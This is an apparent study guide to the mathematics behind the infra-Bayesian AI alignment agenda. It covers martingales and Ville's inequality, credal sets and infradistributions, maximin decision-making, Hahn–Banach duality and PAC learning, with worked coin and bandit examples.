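Suppose policy πₖ flips the left coin k times and the right coin from then on. In μ₁, the resulting measures converge weakly to the measure for "always flip left", because they agree with it on any fixed number of steps once k is large enough. Expected discounted reward also converges to its value under the limit policy. Long-run average reward does not, since it is 0.6 per flip for every πₖ but 0.5 for the limit. A proof that takes a limit of policies can therefore work for discounted rewards but may fail for long-run averages.

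Weak convergence also helps to show that an optimal policy exists. With finitely many actions and observations, the set of policies is compact, so every sequence of policies has a convergent subsequence, and a continuous function of the policy, such as expected discounted reward, attains a maximum. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are *closed* sets of distributions, so they also need a notion of convergence. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, the overview of a series of introductory posts, lists several topologies among the topics in the series' part on credal sets.

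### Conditional expectation and martingales

Let Fₜ be the collection of events whose occurrence is determined by the first t steps. The *conditional expectation* E[X | Fₜ] is the function of those steps that has the same average as X over every event in Fₜ. For the coin agent, it is the average of X over all continuations of the history so far. The abstract definition is necessary when each history has probability zero, as with real-valued observations.

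An agent that flips the right coin 100 times in μ₁ has an expected total of 60. The forecast rises to 1 + 99 × 0.6 = 60.4 if the first flip is heads and falls to 59.4 if it is tails. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is still 60.

The successive forecasts form a *martingale*, a sequence M₀, M₁, M₂, … in which the first t steps determine Mₜ and

E[Mₜ₊₁ | Fₜ] = Mₜ

In a *supermartingale*, the equals sign becomes ≤, as for a gambler's fortune in an unfavourable game. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses these definitions too.

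### Why the truth keeps some of its weight

An agent with a prior over many environments may see misleading evidence early. Martingales limit how far this evidence can lower its belief in the true environment. The derivation below adapts the one in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) to an agent that acts.

Let H be a countable hypothesis class that contains the true environment μ*, with prior weight w > 0. Write wₜ for the posterior weight of μ* after t steps, and ξ for the agent's overall prediction, which averages the predictions of all hypotheses by their current weights. After history h, action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives

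wₜ₊₁ = wₜ · μ*(o | h, a) / ξ(o | h, a)

The policy does not appear in this formula because it contributes the same factor π(a | h) under every hypothesis, which cancels. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) likewise defines the posterior without policy factors.

Let Wₜ = 1/wₜ be the inverse weight. Turning the formula upside down gives

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ · ξ(o | h, a) / μ*(o | h, a)

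Now average over the next observation, using its true probabilities. The sums include only observations that are possible in μ*:

E[Wₜ₊₁ | h, a] = Σ μ*(o | h, a) · Wₜ · ξ(o | h, a) / μ*(o | h, a) = Wₜ · Σ ξ(o | h, a) ≤ Wₜ

The true probabilities cancel, leaving a sum of the agent's predicted probabilities, which is at most 1. This bound holds for every action, so it also holds on average over the policy's actions. The inverse weight is therefore a nonnegative supermartingale.

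We can check this with the coins. Suppose μ₁ is true, with prior weight 0.1, and μ₂ has weight 0.9, so W₀ = 10. If the agent flips the right coin, it predicts heads with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51. Heads changes W to 10 × 0.51/0.6 = 8.5, and tails changes it to 10 × 0.49/0.4 = 12.25. The average of W under μ₁ is 0.6 × 8.5 + 0.4 × 12.25 = 10, which equals W₀.

The sum is below 1 when some hypothesis allows an observation that the truth rules out. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas state that w/wₜ is always a martingale, which is slightly too strong. If one draws balls from an urn that contains only red ones, every draw is evidence against the hypotheses with other colours, so the ratio can only fall. Their conclusion still holds because the next step requires only a supermartingale.

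That step is *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. For a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at W₀ and any λ > 0,

P(Wₜ ≥ λ for some t) ≤ W₀ / λ

Bengio and colleagues explain Ville's inequality with a stock whose price Wₜ is a nonnegative supermartingale. An investor buys at W₀ and sells as soon as the price reaches λ, or at a deadline n if it has not. The investor can't expect a profit, so the expected proceeds are at most W₀. They are also at least λ times the probability that the price reaches λ by the deadline, so that probability is at most W₀/λ. This holds for every n, and countable additivity extends the bound to an unlimited time.

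*Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) notes that Ville's inequality generalizes Markov's inequality. Markov's inequality gives Ville's bound at one fixed time, but summing that bound over infinitely many times would give infinity.

To finish, set λ = 1/(δw). Since W₀ = 1/w,

P(wₜ ≤ δw for some t) ≤ (1/w) · δw = δ

With w = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the inverse weight starts at 10 and the threshold is 200. The probability that the truth's posterior weight ever falls to 0.005 or below is at most 10/200, or 5 percent.

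The bound is often close to the true probability, which is between 3.6 and 4.5 percent for the agent that always flips the right coin. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's inequality as quite tight in practice, apart from the amount by which a process overshoots the threshold.

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the bound is nearly tight. The first observation is 1 with probability δ under the true hypothesis and with certainty under its only rival. After that, both hypotheses predict fair coin flips. With the same numbers as before, there is a 5 percent chance that the probability assigned to the true hypothesis drops from 0.1 to about 0.0055 and stays there, because no later evidence can separate the two hypotheses.

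So the posterior need not concentrate on the true hypothesis. Cohen and Hutter show that, with probability 1, every hypothesis either loses all its weight in the limit or has predictions about the whole future that converge to those of the true hypothesis. For an agent, this convergence covers only what its own policy will lead it to see, so an agent that never flips the left coin can stay wrong about it.

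### How agents use the bound

The algorithm in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* can ask an advisor to act for it, and it permanently discards any hypothesis whose posterior weight falls below a threshold η. It starts with N equally likely hypotheses, so w = 1/N. Setting δw = η in the inequality shows that the probability of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most ηN. Discarding false hypotheses only raises the true one's weight, so the bound still holds. With 10 hypotheses and a threshold of 0.005, the risk is again at most 5 percent. Kosoy's regret bound contains a term proportional to ηN, which presumably accounts for this risk. Other terms grow as η shrinks, so the threshold cannot be arbitrarily low.

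Bengio and colleagues use the bound in a guardrail that vetoes dangerous actions. The guardrail keeps all hypotheses with posterior weight at least α and scores each action by the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. If α is below δw, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk.

The guardrail was tested on a ten-armed bandit that explodes if a reward is too high. There were 1,024 equally likely hypotheses about the rewards, so a 95 percent guarantee requires α below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. When α was close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. A large hypothesis class can therefore make the guarantee too cautious to be useful.

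### When the truth is outside the mixture

If the true environment ν is not in the class, its prior weight is zero and its inverse weight does not exist. One could try to run the derivation for the best available hypothesis μ instead, but the cancellation fails. The observations now follow ν while Bayes' rule still divides by μ, so the average becomes

E[Wₜ₊₁ | h, a] = Wₜ · Σ ξ(o | h, a) · ν(o | h, a) / μ(o | h, a)

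and nothing keeps the sum at or below 1. Suppose an agent considers only that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 or 0.4, with equal weight on each, when the coin is in fact fair. The inverse weight of the 0.6 hypothesis starts at 2. It falls to 1.67 after heads and rises to 2.5 after tails, for an average of about 2.08.

Bengio and colleagues use this kind of example to show that the posterior may not converge. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.6 hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The lead of heads over tails is a random walk, which with probability 1 reaches every whole number, positive and negative. A lead of 14 tails puts the weight of the 0.6 hypothesis below 0.005, and a lead of 14 heads does the same to the 0.4 hypothesis. An agent that discards hypotheses whose weight falls below 0.005 will end up certain of one of them, though neither is true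 and both are equally good.

### What to study

Judging by the agenda's papers, a newcomer needs about half of a graduate probability course.

| Topic | Use in the agenda |
|---|---|
| Kernels and conditional expectation | Often: environments, policies and belief updates |
| Martingales and stopping times | Often: guarantees that hold at all times at once |
| Dominated convergence | Often: exchanging limits and expected values |
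| Weak convergence | Often: existence of optimal policies, closed sets of distributions |
| Markov chains | Often: behaviour of a fixed policy in a Markov decision process |
| Central limit theorems and characteristic functions | Seldom: occasional results on the speed of convergence |
| Stable and infinitely divisible distributions | Seldom |
| Brownian motion and stochastic calculus | Seldom |

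Markov chains matter because a policy that depends only on the current state turns a Markov decision process into a Markov chain. Kosoy relates the loss from a recoverable mistake to how quickly the chain under the optimal policy approaches its long-run behaviour.

Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples* is a good text with plenty of exercises. He offers the fifth edition as a free PDF. Kosoy does not flag chapter 3, but it contains the section on weak convergence. The rest of the chapter is about central limit theorems and can wait. Chapters 2 and 3 of Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms*, also free online, are a shorter route. They cover kernels, the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem and martingales, with exercises, in the form that bandit theory uses.

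## Convex and functional analysis

An agent whose hypotheses are all false can end up certain of one of them. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by allowing hypotheses that describe only part of the world. Suppose an environment produces an infinite sequence of bits x₁x₂x₃… in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits can be anything. The odd bits might come from a fair coin, another agent, or a computation too long for the learner to run.

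No single probability distribution expresses a description that says a sequence's even bits are 0 and says nothing about its odd bits. A distribution that treats the odd bits as fair coin flips assigns probability 1 to about half of them being 1 in the long run, which nothing in the description supports. Any other distribution P has a similar problem. Suppose the even bits are 0 and each odd bit is the value that P makes less likely, given the bits so far. Before every odd bit, someone who believes P is offered a bet that wins 1.10 or loses 1. They will back the likelier value under P every time and lose every time. A prior over many distributions doesn't help, because their weighted average is again a single distribution.

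Course slides from NC State University (2022) list this among the shortcomings of precise probability: it can't model ignorance, and it can't distinguish chance in the world from a lack of knowledge about it. The set of all distributions that fit the description can do both:

C = {P : P(xₙ = 0) = 1 for every even n}

All members of C agree about the even bits, and they disagree about the odd bits as much as possible.

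### Credal sets, lower expectations and maximin

A set of distributions is *convex* if it contains every mixture of its members:

pP + (1 − p)Q is in the set whenever P and Q are, for every p from 0 to 1

A *credal set* is a nonempty set of distributions that is convex and closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every weakly convergent sequence of its members. The set C is a credal set. If P and Q both assign probability 1 to x₂ = 0, so does any mixture of them. Any limit of such distributions does too, because the event depends on a single bit.

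If an urn of red and black balls is either at most a quarter red or at least three quarters red, the set of possible probabilities of drawing red is not convex. An even mixture of one quarter and three quarters is one half, which is outside the set.

The *lower expectation* of a reward f is the smallest expected value that any member of the set gives it:

E_C[f] = min E_P[f] over all P in C

A mixture's expected value lies between those of the distributions it mixes, so adding all mixtures and limits to a set of distributions never changes its lower expectations. Lower expectations can therefore be studied using only credal sets, without loss of generality.

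The *maximin* rule chooses the policy with the best worst case. If E is the set of environments that a hypothesis allows, the agent picks the policy π that maximizes

min V(π, μ, n) over all μ in E

The agenda's newer papers use losses, so there the rule is to minimize the maximum expected loss.

Credal sets are much older than the agenda, and Appel and Kosoy learned of the earlier literature on imprecise probability only after working out parts of it themselves. Other researchers also use them in learning theory. For example, *Credal Learning Theory* (Caprio, Sultana and colleagues, 2024) infers a credal set from several training sets to model how the data may vary between training and deployment. Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism's contribution as combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

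### A coin whose bias is partly known

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin lands heads with probability between 0.3 and 0.6. One ticket pays 1 if the coin lands heads and another pays 1 if it lands tails. Their lower expectations are

E_C[heads] = 0.3, from the distribution with bias 0.3

E_C[tails] = 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, from the distribution with bias 0.6

These minimums sum to 0.7, although the two tickets together always pay exactly 1. The sum is lower because no single distribution is the worst for both tickets.

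In betting terms, a lower expectation is the most the agent will pay. It will buy the heads ticket for up to 0.3 and sell one only for 0.6 or more, since the seller's worst case is the highest chance of heads. Between those prices it does neither, whereas a Bayesian agent has a single price at which it switches from buying to selling. Antonucci's (2012) summer school lecture, *Imprecise Probability Theory*, approaches the subject through such prices.

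The agent therefore can't judge bets one at a time. If the heads ticket costs 0.50 and the tails ticket 0.45, the agent refuses each alone, because their worst-case expected profits are −0.20 and −0.05. But it should buy the pair for 0.95, which gives a certain profit of 0.05.

Refusing to bet can also protect the agent. In a thought experiment from *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, there are two yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to have either answer. A powerful predictor called Omega chooses which one to ask. A correct answer wins 1.10, a wrong one loses 1, and the player may decline. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his answer has no effect on the truth, sees a favourable bet and takes it. But he would get both questions right only a quarter of the time. In every other case Omega can ask one that he gets wrong, so his expected payoff is

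¼ × 1.10 − ¾ × 1 = −0.475

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that contains every way Omega might choose the question. For any pair of answers she might plan to give, some member of the set makes her expected payoff negative. Declining always gives 0, so she declines.

### When a worst case exists

These definitions assume that the minimum exists. If the coin's bias were strictly between 0.3 and 0.6, the heads ticket's expected value could come as close to 0.3 as we like but never reach it. This is one reason to require credal sets to be closed.

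Closedness alone does not guarantee that a set of distributions contains one with the lowest expected reward. Suppose an observation can be any positive integer n and the reward is 1/n. The set of all distributions over the positive integers is closed, and its members can have expected rewards arbitrarily close to 0, but none has an expected reward of exactly 0. Probability can keep shifting to larger integers without the distributions converging to a limit.

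*Compactness* rules this out. With finitely many actions and observations, the infinite histories form a compact space, and so do the distributions over them under weak convergence. Any closed set of these distributions is then compact too. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* shows that the expected value of a continuous reward varies continuously with the distribution. By compactness, every credal set therefore contains a worst case for every continuous reward. (In the proof that the histories are compact, several inequalities have d, the distance between two histories, where they need t, the time at which the histories first differ.)

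Compactness here depends on the kind of convergence. Let Pₖ put all its probability on sequences whose first 1 appears at step k. As k grows, these distributions converge weakly to the one that puts all its probability on the all-zeros sequence. Under *total variation* distance, which is the largest difference in probability over all events, any two of the Pₖ are at the maximum distance, so no subsequence converges and compactness fails.

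The same page proves that a best policy exists. A set of environments gives each policy a credal set over histories, and the literature calls this map from policies to credal sets a *crisp causal law*. Suppose the reward changes by at most γᵗ between histories that first differ at time t. If two policies agree for the first T steps, their expected rewards differ by at most γᵀ in every environment, which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.9 and T = 50. Because this bound is the same for all environments, the worst-case expected reward varies continuously with the policy. The set of policies is compact, so some policy maximizes the worst-case expected reward.

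### The duality between sets and functionals

A credal set gives every continuous reward f a number, its lower expectation. Call this rule h. A rule that assigns numbers to functions is a *functional*, and h has four properties:

- It is monotone: if f ≥ g everywhere, then h(f) ≥ h(g).
- It is concave: h(pf + (1 − p)g) ≥ p·h(f) + (1 − p)·h(g) for p between 0 and 1.
- It scales: h(cf) = c·h(f) for every c ≥ 0.
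- It passes constants through: h(f + c) = h(f) + c.

The duality theorem says that the converse also holds. Every functional with these properties is the lower expectation of exactly one credal set, which is

C = {P : E_P[f] ≥ h(f) for every continuous f}

So an agent's credal set and its list of buying prices carry the same information. For the coin, two prices are enough to recover the set, because the price of the heads ticket implies a bias of at least 0.3 and the price of the tails ticket implies a bias of at most 0.6.

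The theorem needs prices for all rewards, because prices for events alone may not be enough when there are three outcomes a, b and c. Suppose the agent knows only that a is at least as likely as b. The lower probabilities of events then imply only that b has probability at most one half. The distribution (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) meets this condition, even though it makes b more likely than a. The price of a bet that wins 1 on a and loses 1 on b rules this distribution out, because the bet's lower expectation is 0 and its expectation under the distribution is −0.2.

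The proof has three parts.

1. **From sets to functionals.** Each expected value E_P[f] is linear in f, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The other properties hold for each P separately and survive taking the minimum. Weak compactness guarantees that the minimum exists.

2. **No other distribution passes the test.** Suppose Q is not in C. The *Hahn–Banach separation theorem* says that a hyperplane can separate a point from a closed convex set. Under weak convergence, every such hyperplane comes from the expected value of some continuous function, so there is an f with E_Q[f] < E_C[f], and Q fails the test for that f. For a coin with bias 0.7, f is the tails ticket: Q gives it 0.3, which is below 0.4.

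3. **From functionals to sets.** Given h and a reward f, we need a distribution P that satisfies E_P[g] ≥ h(g) for every g, with equality at f. Start with the linear functional L on multiples of f, where L(cf) = c·h(f). The *Hahn–Banach extension theorem* extends L to all continuous functions while keeping L(g) ≥ h(g). Monotonicity then makes L nonnegative on nonnegative functions, and passing constants through makes L(1) = 1. By the *Riesz representation theorem*, a functional like this is the expected value under some probability distribution, which is the P we need.

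Some operations are much easier on one side of the duality. If an agent's prior gives weight ζᵢ to the hypothesis with functional hᵢ, the functional for the whole prior is the weighted average Σ ζᵢhᵢ. With sets of distributions, one has to pick a distribution from each set in every possible way and average each selection using the same weights.

### The minimax theorem

Maximin treats the choice of a policy as a game in which the agent moves first and Murphy, the imaginary opponent, replies with the worst distribution. If Murphy had to move first, the agent could only do better or equally well. The minimax theorem says when the order makes no difference. If A and B are compact convex sets and the payoff u(a, b) is continuous and linear in each argument, then

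max over a of min over b of u(a, b) = min over b of max over a of u(a, b)

Credal sets are convex, so the convexity requirement holds for Murphy. The agent's set of policies must also be convex, which means that the agent can randomize in a way Murphy cannot anticipate.

In Omega's game, if Ingrid must choose her answers in advance, the best she can guarantee is 0, by declining. If Omega's way of choosing questions were fixed first, some pair of answers would earn her at least 0.05, since the four possible pairs average ½ × 1.10 − ½ × 1 = 0.05. Omega can keep her from earning more by always asking the same question. The two orders therefore differ by 0.05.

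If Ingrid flips a private fair coin after hearing the question and answers accordingly, she is right half the time however Omega chose, which guarantees her 0.05 and closes the gap. The advice to refuse Omega's bets therefore depends on Omega being able to predict her answers. Infra-Bayesian papers often consider only deterministic policies for this reason. An agent that wants to randomize can use a random number generator, but the generator is part of the environment, and a hypothesis may allow it to be biased or readable by others.

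The minimax theorem lets us prove that a guarantee is the best possible. To show that no policy can guarantee more than v, it is enough to find one distribution in the credal set against which no policy earns more than v. Under the theorem's conditions, such a distribution always exists for the true maximin value. The theorem also lets us begin a proof about an unknown environment with an agent that knows how Murphy has mixed the environments, which is usually an easier problem. Proofs of regret bounds often use this step.

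### Why separate updates break a plan

An agent also has to revise its credal set as it makes observations. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, it may abandon a plan that it still has good reason to follow.

Suppose an agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, Copy or Reverse, and assigns no probabilities to them. In Copy, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In Reverse, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads".

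After tails, the agent should clearly say "tails", which helps in Copy and makes no difference in Reverse. That leaves the answer after heads.

| Answer after heads | Expected reward before the flip: Copy, Reverse | Worst case | Reward once heads has come up: Copy, Reverse | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.50, 0.75 | 0.50 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| "heads" | 1.00, 0.30 | 0.30 | 1, 0.1 | 0.1 |

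Before the flip, the best plan is to say "tails", which guarantees 0.50. Once heads has come up, separate updates make "heads" look better, with a worst case of 0.1 instead of 0. An agent that switches is guaranteed only 0.30, as judged before the flip. Randomizing does not remove the conflict. The best randomized plan says "heads" after heads with probability 5/19, but after separate updates the agent would want to say "heads" with probability 10/19.

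The updates lose information about the branch that did not happen, so what happens after heads doesn't show how well the agent does overall. In Copy, the agent would have earned 1 after tails, which partly offsets the 0 it gets for saying "tails" after heads. In Reverse, it would have earned only 0.5 after tails, so getting 0.1 for saying "heads" after heads leaves it worse off overall.

### How infradistributions repair it

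Appel and Kosoy's solution attaches two numbers to each distribution P: a scale λ, for how probable P made the observations so far, and a constant b, for the expected reward that P assigns to the branches that did not happen. Such a triple values a reward f at

λ·E_P[f] + b

In the example, both environments give heads probability 0.5, so λ = 0.5 for both. The tails branch contributes b = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in Reverse. Saying "tails" after heads is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.50 in Copy and 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse. Saying "heads" is worth 1.00 in Copy and 0.30 in Reverse. These are the same as the values before the flip, so the agent keeps to its plan.

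The scale preserves how probable each distribution made the observation. If one distribution gave the observation probability 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, updating each distribution separately would discard this difference. Multiplying rewards by 0.01 makes them tiny, so without the constant the less plausible distribution would nearly always be the worst case. If its expected reward in the other branches is 0.6, the constant adds 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594. The distribution's total then varies only between 0.594 and 0.604 whatever the agent does next, so it has little influence on the agent's choice.

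An *infradistribution* is, roughly, a closed convex set of such weighted distributions with constants, normalized so that a reward of 0 everywhere has value 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere has value 1. Normalizing after an update means subtracting the same amount from every constant, then multiplying all the weights and constants by the same factor. In the example, the pairs (λ, b) become (1, 0.5) for Copy and (1, 0) for Reverse. The full definition also adds every element that can never lower a minimum, including some with negative weights, so that two different infradistributions always give different values for at least one reward.

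A credal set is the case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes infradistributions as a generalization of credal sets, which in turn generalize probability distributions. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses credal sets in its third part and introduces more general objects, called contributions and supracontributions, only in its fifth.

The duality extends to infradistributions. For rewards between 0 and 1, infradistributions correspond to functionals that are monotone, concave, uniformly continuous and normalized, but scaling the reward or adding a constant to it need not change the functional's value in the same way. This correspondence is called *Legendre–Fenchel duality*. Intuitively, the straight lines that lie on or above a concave curve determine the curve. Each triple is such a "line", with slope λP and height b at zero.

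It also gives a compact formula for updating. Suppose the agent observes the event Z, and let g be the reward it would have received outside Z. Write [f, g] for the reward that equals f in Z and g outside it. Then

h(f | Z) = (h([f, g]) − h([0, g])) / (h([1, g]) − h([0, g]))

If h is the expected value under a single distribution, the terms in g cancel and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. For a general infradistribution they do not cancel, so the agent's beliefs after an update depend on what it values and on what it would have done in other branches. This is a disadvantage compared with a Bayesian agent, which can update its beliefs before deciding what it wants. If nothing that happens inside Z can affect the worst case, the denominator is zero and the update fails, much as Bayes' rule does for an event of probability zero.

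Some critics would say that if "heads" has the better worst case once the coin has landed, perhaps the earlier plan was the mistake. Kosoy points out that the same objection applies to Bayesians, since nothing forces people to respect their old priors either. She sides with the plan because regret bounds measure performance from the starting point, so an algorithm built to satisfy them should stay consistent with that starting point. This is convincing for someone who wants such bounds, but it gives no independent reason to defer to one's past self. She also accepts that an agent may have good reason to trust its later reasoning more, for example after it has run new computations.

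### Is maximin too pessimistic?

A maximin agent seems to choose plans by how well they would turn out if a meteor struck, which people do not do, since almost any action is compatible with disaster. One critic suggested that an agent that understood all of physics except one particle would treat that particle as an enemy. If data from an experiment on the particle passed through an insecure computer, the agent might destroy the laboratory to be safe.

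Appel and Kosoy reply that the agent applies maximin only within each hypothesis and weighs the hypotheses with an ordinary prior. Suppose it gives 95 percent to the two-coin environment μ₁, in which the right coin yields a reward with probability 0.6 and the left with 0.5, and 5 percent to "anything at all may happen". The second hypothesis has a worst case of 0 for both coins. The right coin is worth 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57 and the left 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, so the agent chooses as if the second hypothesis did not exist. A hypothesis under which the agent's actions make no difference never affects its choice.

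The reply is weaker when some action limits the damage. Suppose a hostile force could do more harm with more energy available, so that burning fuel would protect the agent. Suppose also that burning it loses 0.5 if the world is normal and gains 0.6 if the world is hostile. With a prior of 95 percent on a normal world, the expected loss is 0.475 and the expected gain is 0.03, so the agent leaves the fuel alone. But if both possibilities belonged to a single credal set, with no probabilities assigned between them, the agent might well burn it. The agent's pessimism therefore depends on which uncertainty the designer puts inside a hypothesis and which in the prior over hypotheses, and the mathematics does not determine where to draw that line.

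Learning also limits the pessimism if the hypotheses are narrow enough. Suppose the agent bets on every flip of the coin, which has a fixed bias between 0.3 and 0.6. If the only hypothesis is the whole range, guessing at random is already a maximin policy, because the bias might be exactly 0.5. An agent whose prior also includes narrower ranges has a reason to learn, and if the true bias is 0.3, it can end up winning nearly 70 percent of its bets by choosing tails. If instead the bias may change before every flip, past flips don't help predict the next, and a deterministic agent can't guarantee more than a 0.4 chance of winning each flip. The two situations look the same for a single flip, but the agent can learn to be less pessimistic only when the bias is fixed.

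A reader of Appel and Kosoy's work raised a subtler worry about the size of bets. If the even bits come from a fair coin and the odd bits from another agent who seems to favour 1 slightly, a cautious person might place a small bet on 1. An agent with a single credal set and a fixed bet on offer never has a reason to choose an intermediate stake, because the value it assigns to a bet scales with the stake, so betting either nothing or the maximum is optimal. Appel and Kosoy again answer by including more hypotheses. An agent that gives some weight to the hypothesis that the odd bits are predictable can bet occasionally and stop if it keeps losing. General infradistributions can also favour intermediate stakes, since their functionals need not scale with the stake.

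The main argument for maximin is that it guarantees a minimum level of performance. If the true environment satisfies one of the agent's hypotheses, and the hypotheses are learnable together, the agent does at least as well in the long run as that hypothesis guarantees. Assuming the best case gives no such minimum. Kosoy adds that one popular alternative, minimizing the largest possible regret, reduces to maximin if hypotheses may depend on what the agent values. So the objection does not seem fatal to the theory, but it makes the choice of hypotheses very important, because an agent with only vague hypotheses would have guarantees too weak to be useful.

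### What to learn from Kreyszig, and what to add

Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* covers about half of what these arguments need.

| Chapter | Results to learn | Where they enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Convergence, completeness and continuity in metric spaces | Closed sets of distributions |
| 2 | Normed spaces, dual spaces, and the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a minimum | Existence of a worst case |
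| 4 | The Hahn–Banach extension theorem, Riesz's theorem for functionals on continuous functions, weak and weak* convergence | Duality |

A reader can leave the other main theorems in chapter 4 of Kreyszig, on uniform boundedness, open mappings and closed graphs, until later. Kreyszig uses "weak* convergence" for what Durrett and other probabilists call "weak convergence", which can confuse a reader who uses both books.

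R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's *Convex Analysis* is the best-known text for the missing convex analysis. The essential parts cover separation theorems, conjugate functions, support functions and minimax theory. The upper expectation of a credal set is its support function, and Legendre–Fenchel duality is based on conjugate functions. Rockafellar works in finite dimensions, which is enough for an agent with finitely many possible histories.

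Infinite histories also require the separation theorem in infinite dimensions and the *Banach–Alaoglu theorem*, the general theorem used to prove weak compactness. Chapter 3 of Walter Rudin's *Functional Analysis* covers both. The chapter is terse, so before reading it, it is best to prove the duality theorem for a coin and then for three outcomes, where the separating hyperplanes are points and lines that one can draw.

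## Computational learning theory

The agenda's guarantees require a hypothesis class that an agent can learn. Computational learning theory studies which classes can be learned and how much data and computing time a learner needs. Its basic results cover learners that only predict labels, which is simpler than acting.

For example, suppose a system that runs baths must predict whether its user will find the water too hot. It assumes that the user finds water too hot at or above a fixed threshold, and it considers 1,000 thresholds, from 30.00°C to 39.99°C in steps of 0.01°C. Each threshold gives a hypothesis h, which labels every temperature x as 1 ("too hot") or 0 ("fine").

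### Learning from random examples

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model in 1984. An unknown distribution D supplies the temperatures, independently of one another, and the learner sees each with its correct label y. The *error* of h is the probability that it mislabels a new example:

err(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y)

A class H is *PAC learnable*, for "probably approximately correct", if a single algorithm works for every ε and δ between 0 and 1. Given enough examples, it must return a hypothesis h with

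err(h) ≤ ε, with probability at least 1 − δ

The number of examples may depend on ε and δ, but not on D or on which member of H is true. The smallest number that works is the *sample complexity*. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain in *Understanding Machine Learning* that a learner needs both ε and δ. It needs δ because an unlucky sample might repeat one temperature over and over, and ε because even a representative sample can miss rare cases.

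If H is finite and contains the truth, the learner can return any hypothesis that fits all its examples. The proof takes four steps.

1. Call a hypothesis bad if its error is more than ε. It labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, so some bad hypothesis fits all m examples with probability at most |H|e^(−εm).
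3. The true hypothesis always fits, so the learner always has something to return. It fails only if it returns a bad hypothesis that also fits, so its probability of failure is at most |H|e^(−εm).
4. This is at most δ whenever

m ≥ ln(|H|/δ) / ε

For 1,000 thresholds, an error of 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.01, the bound is ln(100,000)/0.05 = 230.3, so 231 examples are enough. A hypothesis with an error of 0.05 fits all 231 random examples with probability about 0.000007, so even one of a thousand such hypotheses is unlikely to do so. The number of examples needed grows slowly with the size of the class, and a million hypotheses would need only 369.

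*Agnostic* PAC learning drops the assumption that some hypothesis is exactly right. The user's answer might also depend on their mood, so that the same temperature gets different labels on different days. The learner then only has to come close to the best hypothesis in the class:

err(h) ≤ min err(h′) + ε, over all h′ in H

It returns the hypothesis with the fewest errors on its sample. This works if every hypothesis has an observed error rate within ε/2 of its true error. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits how far an average of independent values is likely to fall from its expected value. For one hypothesis, the probability of missing by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−mε²/2). The union bound multiplies this by |H|, so it is enough that

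m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

With the same numbers as before, this is 2 ln(200,000)/0.0025, or 9,765 examples, about 42 times as many.

When the truth is in the class, a single error eliminates a hypothesis, and a hypothesis with an error rate of 0.05 makes a mistake about once in 20 examples. In the agnostic case, where the truth may lie outside the class, even the best hypothesis can make mistakes, so the learner may have to tell an error rate of 0.20 from one of 0.25. Random variation in an error rate observed over m examples shrinks only as 1/√m, so halving the error tolerance ε takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. A better algorithm might improve the constant, but none can avoid the factor 1/ε² in the worst case.

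### VC dimension

For thresholds, 231 examples are more than the learner needs. Consider two stretches of temperatures, one just below the true threshold and one just above it, each with probability ε under D. If the sample contains a temperature from each stretch, every threshold that fits the sample has an error of at most ε. The sample misses a given stretch with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so ln(2/δ)/ε examples are enough. In the example that is 106, even if the threshold can be any real number.

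The number of points a class can label in every possible way is therefore a better measure of the class than its number of hypotheses. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every assignment of 0s and 1s to the points, some hypothesis in the class produces those labels. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one.

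Thresholds have VC dimension 1. Some threshold labels a given temperature too hot and another labels it fine, but no threshold labels 36°C too hot and 38°C fine. Intervals, which label a point 1 if it lies between a and b, have VC dimension 2. Given two points, an interval can contain both, either one alone, or neither, but given three points, no interval contains the outer two without the middle one.

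In these examples the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but this is not true in general. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class built from sin(θx) that has a single parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

The *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* states that, for two labels, the following are equivalent:

- H is PAC learnable.
- H is agnostic PAC learnable.
- Every rule that minimizes errors on the sample learns H, in both settings.
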